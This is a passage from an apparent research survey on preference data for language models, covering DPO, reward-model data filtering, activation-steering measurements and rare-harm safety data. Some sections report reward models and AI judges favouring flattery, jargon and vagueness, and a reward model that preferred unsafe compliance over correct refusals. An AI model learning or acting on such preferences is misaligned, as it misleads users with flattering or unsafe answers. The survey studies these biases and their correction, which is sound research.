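In a smaller experiment with 2,000 selected pairs, the results depended on the dataset. On summarization, training on the selected pairs gave a win rate of 83%, while training on all 93,000 gave 37%. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's conversation dataset, the selected pairs gave 90% and the full set 92%, a difference within the noise for 400 test prompts. The judge for HH-RLHF chose which response was "more helpful or harmless", so a loss of harmlessness could have gone unnoticed.

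This selection rule favors distinctions that a model can learn early. A distinction that decides one pair in 10,000 was probably missing from the 2,000 pairs that trained the small policy. That policy's margin on such a pair would depend on other qualities of the responses, and the pair would rank high only if those qualities happened to favor the response labeled as better. The strong results therefore suggest that average chat quality depends mostly on distinctions that a model can learn from about 2,000 pairs, which fits the sharpening account, but only for average chat quality.

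#### A similar rule for reward models

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the absolute gap between the model's scores for the two responses, and retrained on the pairs with the largest gaps. This drops pairs whose responses score about the same. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the gap, it keeps pairs in which the response the annotator rejected scores much higher.

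Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that a label records a full win even when only 60% of annotators would agree with it. They derive the resulting mean squared error in the training loss as

$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}\,p)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log^2\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\Big]$$

where $p$ is the true probability that the labeled winner is preferred and $\sigma$ is the probability that the reward model gives it. The first factor is small when $p$ is high and varies little, which seems to favor pairs with large gaps. But splitting the error into two factors treats $p$ and $\sigma$ as independent, although the paper defines both from the same reward model. If they are equal, each pair contributes

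$$(1-p)^2\log^2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is zero for a toss-up and largest when $p$ is about 78%. The theory therefore gives no good reason to discard toss-ups, and any support for the rule must come from the experiments.

Those went well. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts:

| Policy | Share of pairs kept | Helpfulness win rate, all pairs → kept pairs | Harmlessness win rate, all pairs → kept pairs |
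|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 40% | 52% → 59% | 77% → 81% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 60% | 74% → 86% | 86% → 93% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50% | 61% → 66% | 68% → 84% |

The team picked the best share for each model using these same scores, which makes the gains look larger. For example, random subsets picked in the same way beat the full Mistral set by 4.5 points overall. The selected pairs still scored 6 to 9 points higher than the best random subsets. The reward models' held-out accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

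When Lin and colleagues kept less than 50% to 60% of the pairs, performance generally fell. They think the reward model had learned "a relatively simplified preference". They had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Small gaps seem to mark doubtful labels, though some of these labels will again reflect real disagreement rather than mistakes.

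### Better answers or bigger gaps

Pairs with a large gap also tend to have a better chosen response, and that, rather than the gap, could be why these filters work. To separate the two effects, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025, *What Matters in Data for DPO?*) used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to grade several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. They then built DPO datasets in which they controlled both the quality of the chosen response and the size of the gap.

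Improving the chosen responses while holding the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses nearly constant raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised it by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. The changes in quality and in the gap were of similar size on the reward model's scale. Each unit of quality added 2 to 4 points, and each unit of gap added less than 1.

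DPO with the best available chosen responses, and rejected ones from the current policy, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%. The team also tried training without rejected responses, and imitating the chosen ones raised the win rate to 35.8%, more than nine tenths of the gain. If a model can get most of the improvement without comparisons, the win rate is a poor measure of what it learns from them.

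Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Suppose 90% of the chosen answers about combining two medicines warn that it is dangerous. If 90% of the rejected answers do too, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for warnings is 1, and DPO doesn't make them more common. If only 10% of the rejected answers warn, the ratio is 9, and warnings become much more common. So the rejected responses can determine whether the model learns a distinction, even if their overall quality has little effect on average.

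### What the filters leave out

A model's average score can hide losses on individual benchmarks. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open DPO datasets using eight models and 14 benchmarks. The mixture from *Tulu 3*, with about 270,000 pairs, gave the best average for every model. A dataset of programming pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, but its average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.1 because scores on other tests fell.

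The team then built a smaller mixture from all five datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts and a chosen response that a reward model scored above the rejected one. The second condition alone ruled out 20% to 30% of the pairs in four of the datasets. They also dropped very easy prompts, duplicates, and pairs whose chosen response had a low score.

| Training data for the Llama model | Average of 14 benchmarks | Truthfulness | Instruction following | HumanEval |
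|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* mixture, about 270,000 pairs | 54.0 | 56.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Filtered mixture, 170,000 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| With 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs added | 55.4 | 63.9 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| With another 3,000 pairs on information and reasoning | 56.0 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 69.1 |

After the filter removed 100,000 pairs, instruction following and programming became slightly worse, but a gain in truthfulness kept the average from falling. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that their quality rule had removed too many useful prompts. They put some pairs back, and the last 3,000 of these had prompts of only average quality.

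These differences are small, and the paper's explanation is hard to check. It reports that the last 3,000 pairs raised the share of information-seeking prompts from 33.4% to 38.7%, which is impossible because 3,000 pairs are less than 2% of a dataset of 190,000. Still, the experiment shows how a filter can damage one skill while the average rises. The team could notice the damage because it had benchmarks for that skill, but it had none that would have shown similar damage to safety.

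Of these four studies, only the one by Lin and colleagues scored harmlessness separately. They also tested for sycophancy and behavior linked to AI risk, and found no general worsening. But their harmlessness score is an average over many kinds of request, and none of the four studies reports results for rare prompts or for different groups of people.

A margin filter drops pairs whose two answers get nearly equal scores from a reward model, which can happen when the answers are similarly worded. The pairs most likely to be lost are therefore probably both rare and subtle. A rare pair with an obvious difference is more likely to be kept.

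### What the pairs contain

A developer could examine what preference pairs reward instead of judging them by a score. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and applied it to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers.

The method first converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. The sign of a feature indicates which response has more of it.

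Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its answers don't correlate significantly with the feature, the team discards the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

The last step estimates how each feature $z_j$ affects the chance that the first response wins, given the difference in length $\ell$:

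$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

The first two steps don't use the labels. They show how the paired responses differ, and therefore which preferences the dataset can measure. The last step shows which preferences the annotators expressed. It finds correlations, so a feature may only accompany what the annotators cared about, but a reward model can still learn the correlation.

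#### A few features, and a long tail

Movva and colleagues tested how much these features explain by comparing them with an ordinary reward model. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair won by the first response above a random pair won by the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.67 and the reward model 0.77. Averaged across datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing, but the share was 93% on Chatbot Arena and only 30% on HH-RLHF.

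A short list of features therefore accounts for most of what a reward model can predict about Arena votes. This is consistent with the sharpening account, since a model could learn such a list early and use the rest of the data to refine the weights. HH-RLHF is a reason not to generalize from this result, because whether a refusal is good depends on the request, and the method uses only the responses. Adding interactions between prompt and response to the embeddings improved prediction on HH-RLHF but did not close the gap.

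The team also tried up to 128 features. Average AUC didn't improve, but in one dataset, Community Alignment, the number of distinct, describable features rose from 24 to 72. Some of these may be finer versions of the first 24, but a dataset can contain dozens of further regularities that don't improve average prediction. The method would still miss the rarest distinctions, because a feature that appears in one pair in 10,000 hardly helps to reconstruct the data.

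#### Conflicting preferences

Different datasets often reward opposite things:

| Kind of response | Where it does better | Where it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | HH-RLHF, where complying with violent or illegal requests lowers the win rate by 14 points | Chatbot Arena, where refusing lowers it by 31 points |
| Giving a definitive answer or opinion | Reddit (8 points) | PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contentious topics (8 points) |
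| Making a flippant joke | Reddit and Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| Using an informal tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |

Developers often combine such datasets. In a mixture, opposite preferences can cancel out, and adding more of one dataset can reverse something the model learned from another. The average score may hardly change even then.

The reasons behind some preferences are also easy to misread. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that they disliked these mentions because they were irrelevant to the question. A reward model might instead learn to penalize the topic in general, and more pairs of the same kind would reinforce that mistake.

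Prose instead of bulleted lists is the least popular feature in that dataset and the one on which annotators differ most. The team estimates that 18% of annotators prefer prose. A filter that removes pairs where the less popular style won would delete much of the evidence of what those annotators like.

### Reversing 1,000 labels

The strongest feature in the Arena data was voters' dislike of refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was most active and found that one response correctly refused a harmful request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

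The team swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs, starting with those where the feature was strongest, and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The data came from two Arena releases that together held about 240,000 votes before filtering. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changes in its other scores, including mathematics and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

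Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels at random changes accuracy far less. The result therefore matches the new-distinctions account's prediction that changing one class of pairs affects the matching test cases but not the others. A developer who measured only general performance would not have noticed that those 1,000 labels mattered.

The experiment is weaker evidence that late pairs teach a model new distinctions. The original model scored 8.9%, far below chance, so it could already tell safe answers from unsafe ones but preferred the unsafe ones. The new labels mostly reversed that preference. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the team didn't train a policy on it. When they recomputed Arena's ratings with the 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points.

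### Surface features

Reward models can also amplify a slight tendency in their data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to increase that feature while keeping the content otherwise as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

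The models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time, averaged over the five features. The reward models conflicted with it most on jargon and vagueness, over 50% of the time, and least on list formatting, about 15% of the time. The chatbot judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. This slight preference can have a large effect on pairs that are otherwise equal. If a reward model adds even 0.01 to the score of an answer with jargon, that answer wins every such pair. The test therefore shows the direction of a bias better than its strength. But when people took the same test, their choices correlated slightly negatively with the five features on average (−0.12), while a reward model's correlated positively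 (0.36).

All four reward models were trained on Skywork AI's earlier dataset. So were the reward models that Deng and colleagues used to select pairs and that Pan and colleagues used to grade answers. Some of the "clear" pairs and "high-quality" answers in those studies may therefore have earned those labels only because of extra lists or jargon. Controlling win rates for length removes only the bias toward longer answers.

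Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the rejected one. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The overall RewardBench score stayed about the same, so the new pairs would have looked redundant on that benchmark alone.

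## Measurements inside trained models: one direction or many

Experiments that change the data show which pairs affect a model's choices. Comparing the model's activations before and after preference training shows more directly what changed. An activation is a list of numbers (4,096 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model) that represents the text so far at one layer. The activation at the last layer determines the probability of every possible next token.

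If preference training moves the activations in the same direction on every prompt, adding a single steering vector to the original model's activations should reproduce most of the training's effect. If the direction depends on the prompt, the model could learn more from later preference pairs.

### The case for one direction

Raina and colleagues, whose claim about a shared shift came up earlier, start from how a model chooses its next token. Each token $y$ has a fixed output vector $e_y$. The token's log-probability is the inner product of $e_y$ with the final activation $h(x)$, minus a term that is the same for all tokens. That term cancels when one compares two candidate tokens:

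$$\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x) = \langle h(x),\, v\rangle, \qquad v = e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$$

DPO lowers its loss by widening this gap, and the quickest way to widen it is to move $h(x)$ along $v$.

To see whether real training does something similar, the team trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two datasets, one of them HH-RLHF. They recorded the final activation for each of $N$ held-out prompts before and after training, then averaged the shifts:

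$$v^\star = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_i) - h_0(x_i)\big)$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The shift on a single prompt mostly had a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.96 with the average shift. The team also arranged all the shifts in a matrix and looked for its main directions. The second direction was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first.

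They then subtracted $v^\star$ from the tuned model's activations, which steadily lowered its scores for quality and safety. At full strength, the subtraction made the model behave almost like the original. Adding a preference vector to the original model improved the same kinds of scores up to a moderate strength, beyond which the answers drifted off topic.

A few details weaken the result. In one place the paper defines $v^\star$ as the average shift, in another as an average of the token differences $v$, and in its conclusion as a single token difference. These vectors don't have to point the same way. The team also set $\beta$ to 1, ten times a common choice, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. They report no control, such as the shift after training on randomly labeled pairs, so some of the shared direction may come from fine-tuning on this kind of text rather than from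 the preferences.

Suppose the shift were identical on every prompt. Adding a fixed vector $s$ to the final activation changes the log-odds between tokens $a$ and $b$ by $\langle s, e_a - e_b\rangle$, whatever the prompt. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the related point that a steering vector is equivalent to a change in a bias term, a constant that a layer adds for every input. Say the shift makes the odds of opening with a refusal 20 times higher. If the original model refused a dangerous request half the time, the shifted model refuses it 95% of the time. On a harmless request, the chance of a refusal rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. It also rises to only 1 in 500 on a dangerous request that the original model treated as harmless. A uniform shift at this layer can therefore only sharpen, because it can't separate prompts that the original model treated alike.

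### Support from small experiments

Two other studies from 2025 also found that a few directions go a long way, though both used very little data.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The method, activation patching, copies one layer's activations from the tuned model into the original model and measures how much this favors the preferred response. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. At layer 9, patching in only the four main components of the tuned activations had almost the same effect as patching in all of them (a log-probability change of 161.6 against 160.3).

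These results provide little evidence about preference training in particular. Chaudhury describes the tuned version as the product of supervised fine-tuning, while another of the 2025 studies lists RLHF as well for the same model. Either way, the comparison includes the effect of training on example answers. In addition, the four components summarize the tuned model's activations, not the difference between the two models, so they aren't four directions of change.

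The evidence for localization is odd too. In a regression, layer 8 was the only layer where the distance between the two models' activations predicted the gain. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance went with a smaller gain.

In the other study, *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (2025), La Cava and Tagarelli extracted steering vectors from just 100 preference pairs without any training. They ran the chosen and rejected responses through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a scaled version of the resulting vector to one layer whenever the model generated text.

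Vectors from pairs of mathematics answers raised scores on the mathematics test GSM8K for all five models, by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. Vectors from programming pairs did about the same on HumanEval:

| Model | GSM8K, original → steered | HumanEval, original → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34% → 41% | 38% → 48% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 62% → 70% | 60% → 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 72% → 82% | 78% → 80% |
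| Mistral, 7 billion | 45% → 53% | 15% → 23% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 75% → 77% | 52% → 60% |

A fixed vector can't teach a model arithmetic, so gains like these must come from abilities the model already had. This is good evidence that a few pairs can be enough for sharpening. The size of the gains is less certain, because the tests were shortened versions of the benchmarks and the table gives the best configuration for each model, which La Cava and Tagarelli found by grid search.

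The steered models also beat models trained with DPO on the same 100 pairs, but this doesn't show that 100 pairs can replace the tens of thousands that developers normally use. Four of the five models had already been through preference training, so in those four the vectors added to its effect rather than reproducing it.

The experiment also provides some evidence against a single direction. The mathematics vector lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's programming score from 60% to 56%, and the programming vector lowered its mathematics score from 62% to 57%. If both vectors had pointed along one general direction for better answers, each should have helped with the other task, as sometimes happened in the larger models.

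### Where the derivation stops

The formula from Raina and colleagues gives one direction for each pair of candidate tokens. The earlier objection from *MetaSteer* is that those tokens vary across examples. If a question is about mixing two dangerous medicines, the better answer might begin with "Never" and the worse one with "Sure". If the medicines are harmless, the preference could be reversed. The formula then gives $e_{\text{Never}} - e_{\text{Sure}}$ for the first pair and its negative for the second. No fixed shift can satisfy both, so the model has to distinguish the prompts.

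*MetaSteer* shows in its version of the derivation that, for whole responses, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ. After that token, the model's inputs differ, so its activations differ too and the terms no longer cancel.

DPO also changes weights, not activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) contrasts steering, which replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \delta h$, with fine-tuning, which replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + \delta W$. Fine-tuning adds $\delta W h$ to the layer's output, and this term depends on $h$ even though $\delta W$ is constant. The derivation therefore can't guarantee a shared direction in the activations, so whether one exists has to be measured.

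### What the high cosines leave room for

A cosine of 0.94 leaves a perpendicular part about a third as long as the whole shift. If the shifts have similar lengths, this part can't lie along a single second direction, because that direction would then be much more than a tenth as strong as the first. It must be spread over more than a dozen directions. Some of it is probably noise, but it could also include changes specific to certain prompts.

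The measurements would also miss a different shift on rare prompts. Suppose 99.1% of prompts shift in one direction and 0.9% shift equally far in a perpendicular one. The second direction would be less than a tenth as strong as the first, so the matrix would look as one-dimensional as the one Raina and colleagues report. In a sample of 500 prompts, only four or five would shift in the second direction. If such prompts made up one in 10,000, the sample would most likely contain none.

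A more basic limitation is that cosine similarity doesn't measure length. Raina and colleagues describe the shift on prompt $x$ as $\alpha(x)\,v^\star$, where the strength $\alpha$ can vary. A model could learn to move strongly toward refusal when a prompt mentions two medicines that are dangerous together, and hardly at all otherwise. Its shifts would all be parallel even though it had learned a new distinction. This is plausible, because they cite earlier work in which safety training left harmless inputs almost unchanged and sharply redirected unsafe ones.

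Finding one direction therefore doesn't establish sharpening. The subtraction test is better evidence, since removing the same vector from every prompt nearly restored the original behavior. The strength probably doesn't vary much on ordinary prompts. But the scores were averages, so the test has the same weakness on rare prompts as a win rate.

### Which weight changes force a fixed direction

Theory can narrow down when a shared direction is inevitable. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studies linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. In this setting, the output at position $i$ is

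$$o_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\, W_O W_V z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of token $j$, and the weight $s_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ draws on it. The query and key matrices determine these weights, and the value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ determine what gets written into the result.

The paper considers the smallest kind of update, a rank-one change, which has the form $b\,a^{\top}$ for two vectors $a$ and $b$. Making this change to $W_V$ alters the output by

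$$\Delta o_i = \Big(\sum_j s_{ij}\,\langle a, z_j\rangle\Big)\, W_O\, b$$

The part in brackets is a number, and $W_O b$ is a fixed vector. Every shift therefore lies along the same line, regardless of the data. The same is true of a rank-one change to $W_O$. But a rank-one change to the queries or keys alters the weights, which gives

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_j \Delta s_{ij}\, W_O W_V z_j$$

This is a mixture of vectors that come from the tokens in the prompt, so its direction depends on what the prompt contains.

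The experiments agreed with the proof. Changes to the value and output matrices shifted activations along exactly one direction. Changes to the query and key matrices spread the shifts over more directions and had to be larger to have a comparable effect on behavior. When all the matrices could change, the query and key changes still contributed meaningfully, but their effect didn't simply add to that of the others.

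Even when the direction must be fixed, the number in brackets depends on the prompt and is close to zero unless some token's activation has a component along $a$. A rank-one change could therefore act almost only on prompts that mention a particular medicine, so finding a single direction would again not rule out a new distinction.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices in many layers, usually with updates of rank much higher than one. The architecture therefore doesn't force the near-uniform shift in LLaMA-2-7B. The shift more likely reflects what the training pairs had in common, so other data could produce a different pattern.

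*MetaSteer* offers some evidence that the pattern depends on the content. It trains small changes to all four attention matrices using preference pairs that cover many concepts. For 150 concepts and six models, the team compared the average shift with a conventional steering vector for the same concept. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching to another language or output format, but less well for concepts such as how an argument is framed, which require different changes in different places. Where agreement was poor, some other fixed vector might still have fitted better. Still, style and format seem easiest to capture with one direction, and average chat scores also reward them heavily.

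### Several axes in the same comparisons

Reward models provide another way to count directions. The last layer of a reward model usually computes its score as $w^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the activation for a prompt and response, so a single vector $w$ represents everything the model prefers. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) replaced this vector with many. Luo, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's activation from the chosen one's for about 550,000 preference pairs. They then used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most, and treated each direction as a separate reward.

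The table compares an ordinary reward with a single score to the best of the first 100 axes on each test, in percent correct:

| Test | 2 billion parameters: single score | Best axis | 8 billion parameters: single score | Best axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 73.3 | 73.5 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 46.7 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 89.9 |
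| Humor | 69.0 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 95.2 |

The first axis alone did about as well as the trained reward on RewardBench as a whole, but other axes did much better on user-friendliness and humor. Looking only at the overall score would therefore give the false impression that one direction was enough.

The team picked the best axis using the test scores, and some of the tests have fewer than 100 pairs. If all 100 axes performed at chance, the best would still get around 65% right on a test of that size. The scores of 79.8% and 96.4% are well above that, but choosing the axis this way inflates the gains.

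It is less clear that these are axes of *preference*. Principal component analysis uses the matrix $\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}]$, where $z$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected activations. Swapping the labels on a pair turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves $zz^{\top}$ unchanged. The method also centers the data first, removing the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. The axes therefore mostly describe how the responses differ, as do the features that Movva and colleagues found in datasets.

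Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that preference learning approximates principal component analysis, but their argument depends on the sign of the constant $c$ in the approximation $1-\sigma(u) \approx \tfrac12 + cu$. That constant is $-\tfrac14$. With that value and centered data, the only solution to their equation is $w = 0$, a reward model that gives every response the same score.

When the team fitted the weights of 100 axes to five examples of a given preference, the smaller model averaged 90% across five kinds of preference, including humor and scientific rigor. The same procedure with random directions, used as a control, reached 85%, and the single score reached 71%. Most of the gain over the single score therefore came from having several directions to choose from. The result shows that the activations contain usable information that a single score leaves out.

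The fitted weights also varied by task. For ordinary chat, most of the weight was on the first few axes, while for safety and hard chat it was spread more evenly across the axes. This could mean that safety depends on many weaker directions, or that 15 examples weren't enough to tell which axes mattered.

### How much of the change is style

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tried to name the directions that preference training uses. They worked with instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters and left the models' weights unchanged. A sparse autoencoder converted the activations at one layer into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning, such as punctuation in code. The researchers then trained a small adapter on UltraFeedback to choose which features to strengthen or weaken at each token. They used SimPO, a relative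 of DPO that needs no reference model.

The adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one. This doesn't directly contradict the high cosines from the DPO experiment, because the combined effect of 58 features could still point in roughly the same direction each time. But the team also tried fixed steering vectors, which didn't reduce the preference loss nearly enough, so the shift had to depend on the input, at least for this objective.

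The team used a language model to sort the features by their descriptions. Style features covered things like list formatting and punctuation, while alignment features covered ideas like honesty and safety. They then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss again:

| Condition | Loss, 2 billion parameters | Loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
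| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Ferrao and colleagues emphasize the loss per feature, which was nearly 37 times higher for style features than for alignment features in the smaller model and nearly 6 times higher in the larger one. The share of the total improvement is easier to interpret. Switching off the style features removed 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, while switching off the alignment features removed 1% and 6%. In the larger model, more than half of the improvement remained with both groups off, so most of what the adapter did there was neither style nor alignment as the team classified them.

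The larger model didn't need style to fit the data either. A new adapter without access to style features achieved 96% of the original improvement. There seem to be many ways to predict the same preferences, and training happened to favor style when it was available.

The adapted models were also bad chatbots. On AlpacaEval, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and it got every GSM8K question wrong. The team suspects that training pushed the style features to extremes because there was no penalty for moving far from the original model. Their measurements therefore show which features lower a preference loss on UltraFeedback, not quite the same thing as what a working chatbot learns from preference data.

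### Wrong rankings seldom flip

If later pairs mostly sharpen distinctions the model already makes, training should widen the gaps on pairs it already ranks correctly and rarely correct the others. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is stricter than the accuracy of DPO's implied score, which only requires the preferred response to have gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

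Researchers measured ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets for well-known tuned models of the time, including Llama 2 Chat. They also trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. By the time the validation loss reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the original model ranked wrongly. The loss fell throughout, mainly because training widened the gap between the two responses in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

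The DPO loss explains much of this. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, a loss of 0.64 is enough to flip the ranking. With $c = 20$, which is easy to reach when responses are hundreds of tokens long, the loss has to fall to 0.13. With $c = 50$, it has to fall to 0.007, by which point the pair has almost no weight in the updates.

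Even perfect training on this objective would leave some rankings wrong. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers the better response, perfect training changes the log-ratio by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a ranking whose log-ratio is wrong by 20 should flip only if more than 88% of annotators agree. The team calculated the accuracy that perfect training would reach and found that real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short, so the objective's limits account for only part of the problem.

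A model can learn from a pair and still rank it wrongly. If training reduces $c$ from 20 to 12, the odds of the better response over the worse one rise about 3,000-fold, but ranking accuracy stays the same. Length also distorts ranking accuracy, because longer responses generally have lower probabilities and people often prefer them. Higher ranking accuracy didn't always mean a better chatbot, either. In one model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

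More recent results suggest that the difficulty lies partly in DPO and fixed datasets, not in preference data itself. Chen and colleagues recommended training on responses from the current policy, and the 2026 experiment by Asghari and colleagues found large gains from doing this. Movva and colleagues reversed many of a reward model's choices on safety questions by correcting 1,000 labels. A reward model has no reference probabilities to overcome, so its wrong rankings are easier to correct. Neither experiment measured how often a policy's own rankings flip.

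### Measuring the shift at several dataset sizes

None of these studies measures the directions at more than one dataset size. Chen and colleagues come closest because they followed their models throughout training, but they made several passes over the same pairs and tracked rankings rather than activations. The evidence therefore shows the total effect of preference training, without separating the effect of the first thousand pairs from that of the last thousand.

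A suitable experiment would train the same model with DPO on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. One pair in a thousand would concern a rare distinction, such as which medicines are dangerous together, so the three sets would contain 1, 10 and 100 relevant pairs. A second series of runs would replace those pairs with ordinary ones.

Researchers would then record the shift in activations on several hundred common prompts and several hundred rare ones. They would also need look-alike prompts, such as questions about medicines that are safe to combine. Otherwise, they could mistake a general change in how the model answers medical questions for knowledge of the dangerous combinations.

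| Measurement | If later pairs sharpen | If later pairs add distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift on common prompts | Keeps its direction as the data grow | Keeps its direction as the data grow |
| Shift on rare prompts compared with look-alikes | Any difference present at 1,000 pairs only gets larger in proportion | A new difference in strength or direction appears at 10,000 or 100,000 pairs |
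| The same comparison without the rare pairs in training | Little changes | The new difference disappears |

More data normally means more updates, which would lengthen the shift even if the later pairs contained nothing new. Comparing models at equal KL divergence from the reference model would reduce this problem. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show which small differences are noise, and a run with shuffled labels would show how much of the shift is unrelated to preferences.

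A difference in activations could still be a by-product that doesn't affect the answers. To test this, researchers could take the model trained on 100,000 pairs and subtract the part of the shift specific to the rare prompts from the model's activations. If that part carries the new distinction, the model should again get the dangerous combinations wrong, while its answers about safe ones and its overall win rate stay about the same.

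## Rare harms and edge cases

Developers have come closest to running this experiment in safety training. Dangerous requests are a small part of what people ask a chatbot, so a developer can add examples about them in steps, leave the rest of the data unchanged, and count harmful answers separately from the average score.

Examples of rare harms and edge cases can improve a model in three ways. The model may refuse more reliably where it already tended to refuse, which is sharpening. It may start to recognize a category of harm it used to miss. Or it may get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that look alike, and so answer more of the harmless ones. The last two count as new distinctions.

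### Llama 2's safety data in six steps

Meta ran an early version of this experiment in 2023 for *Llama 2*. The team kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model, with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Two of Meta's reward models then scored the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each on a separate set of test prompts.

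Mean helpfulness stayed constant, while mean safety rose sharply. The answers with the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared. A developer who tracked only average helpfulness would have concluded that the 100,000 extra examples had no effect.

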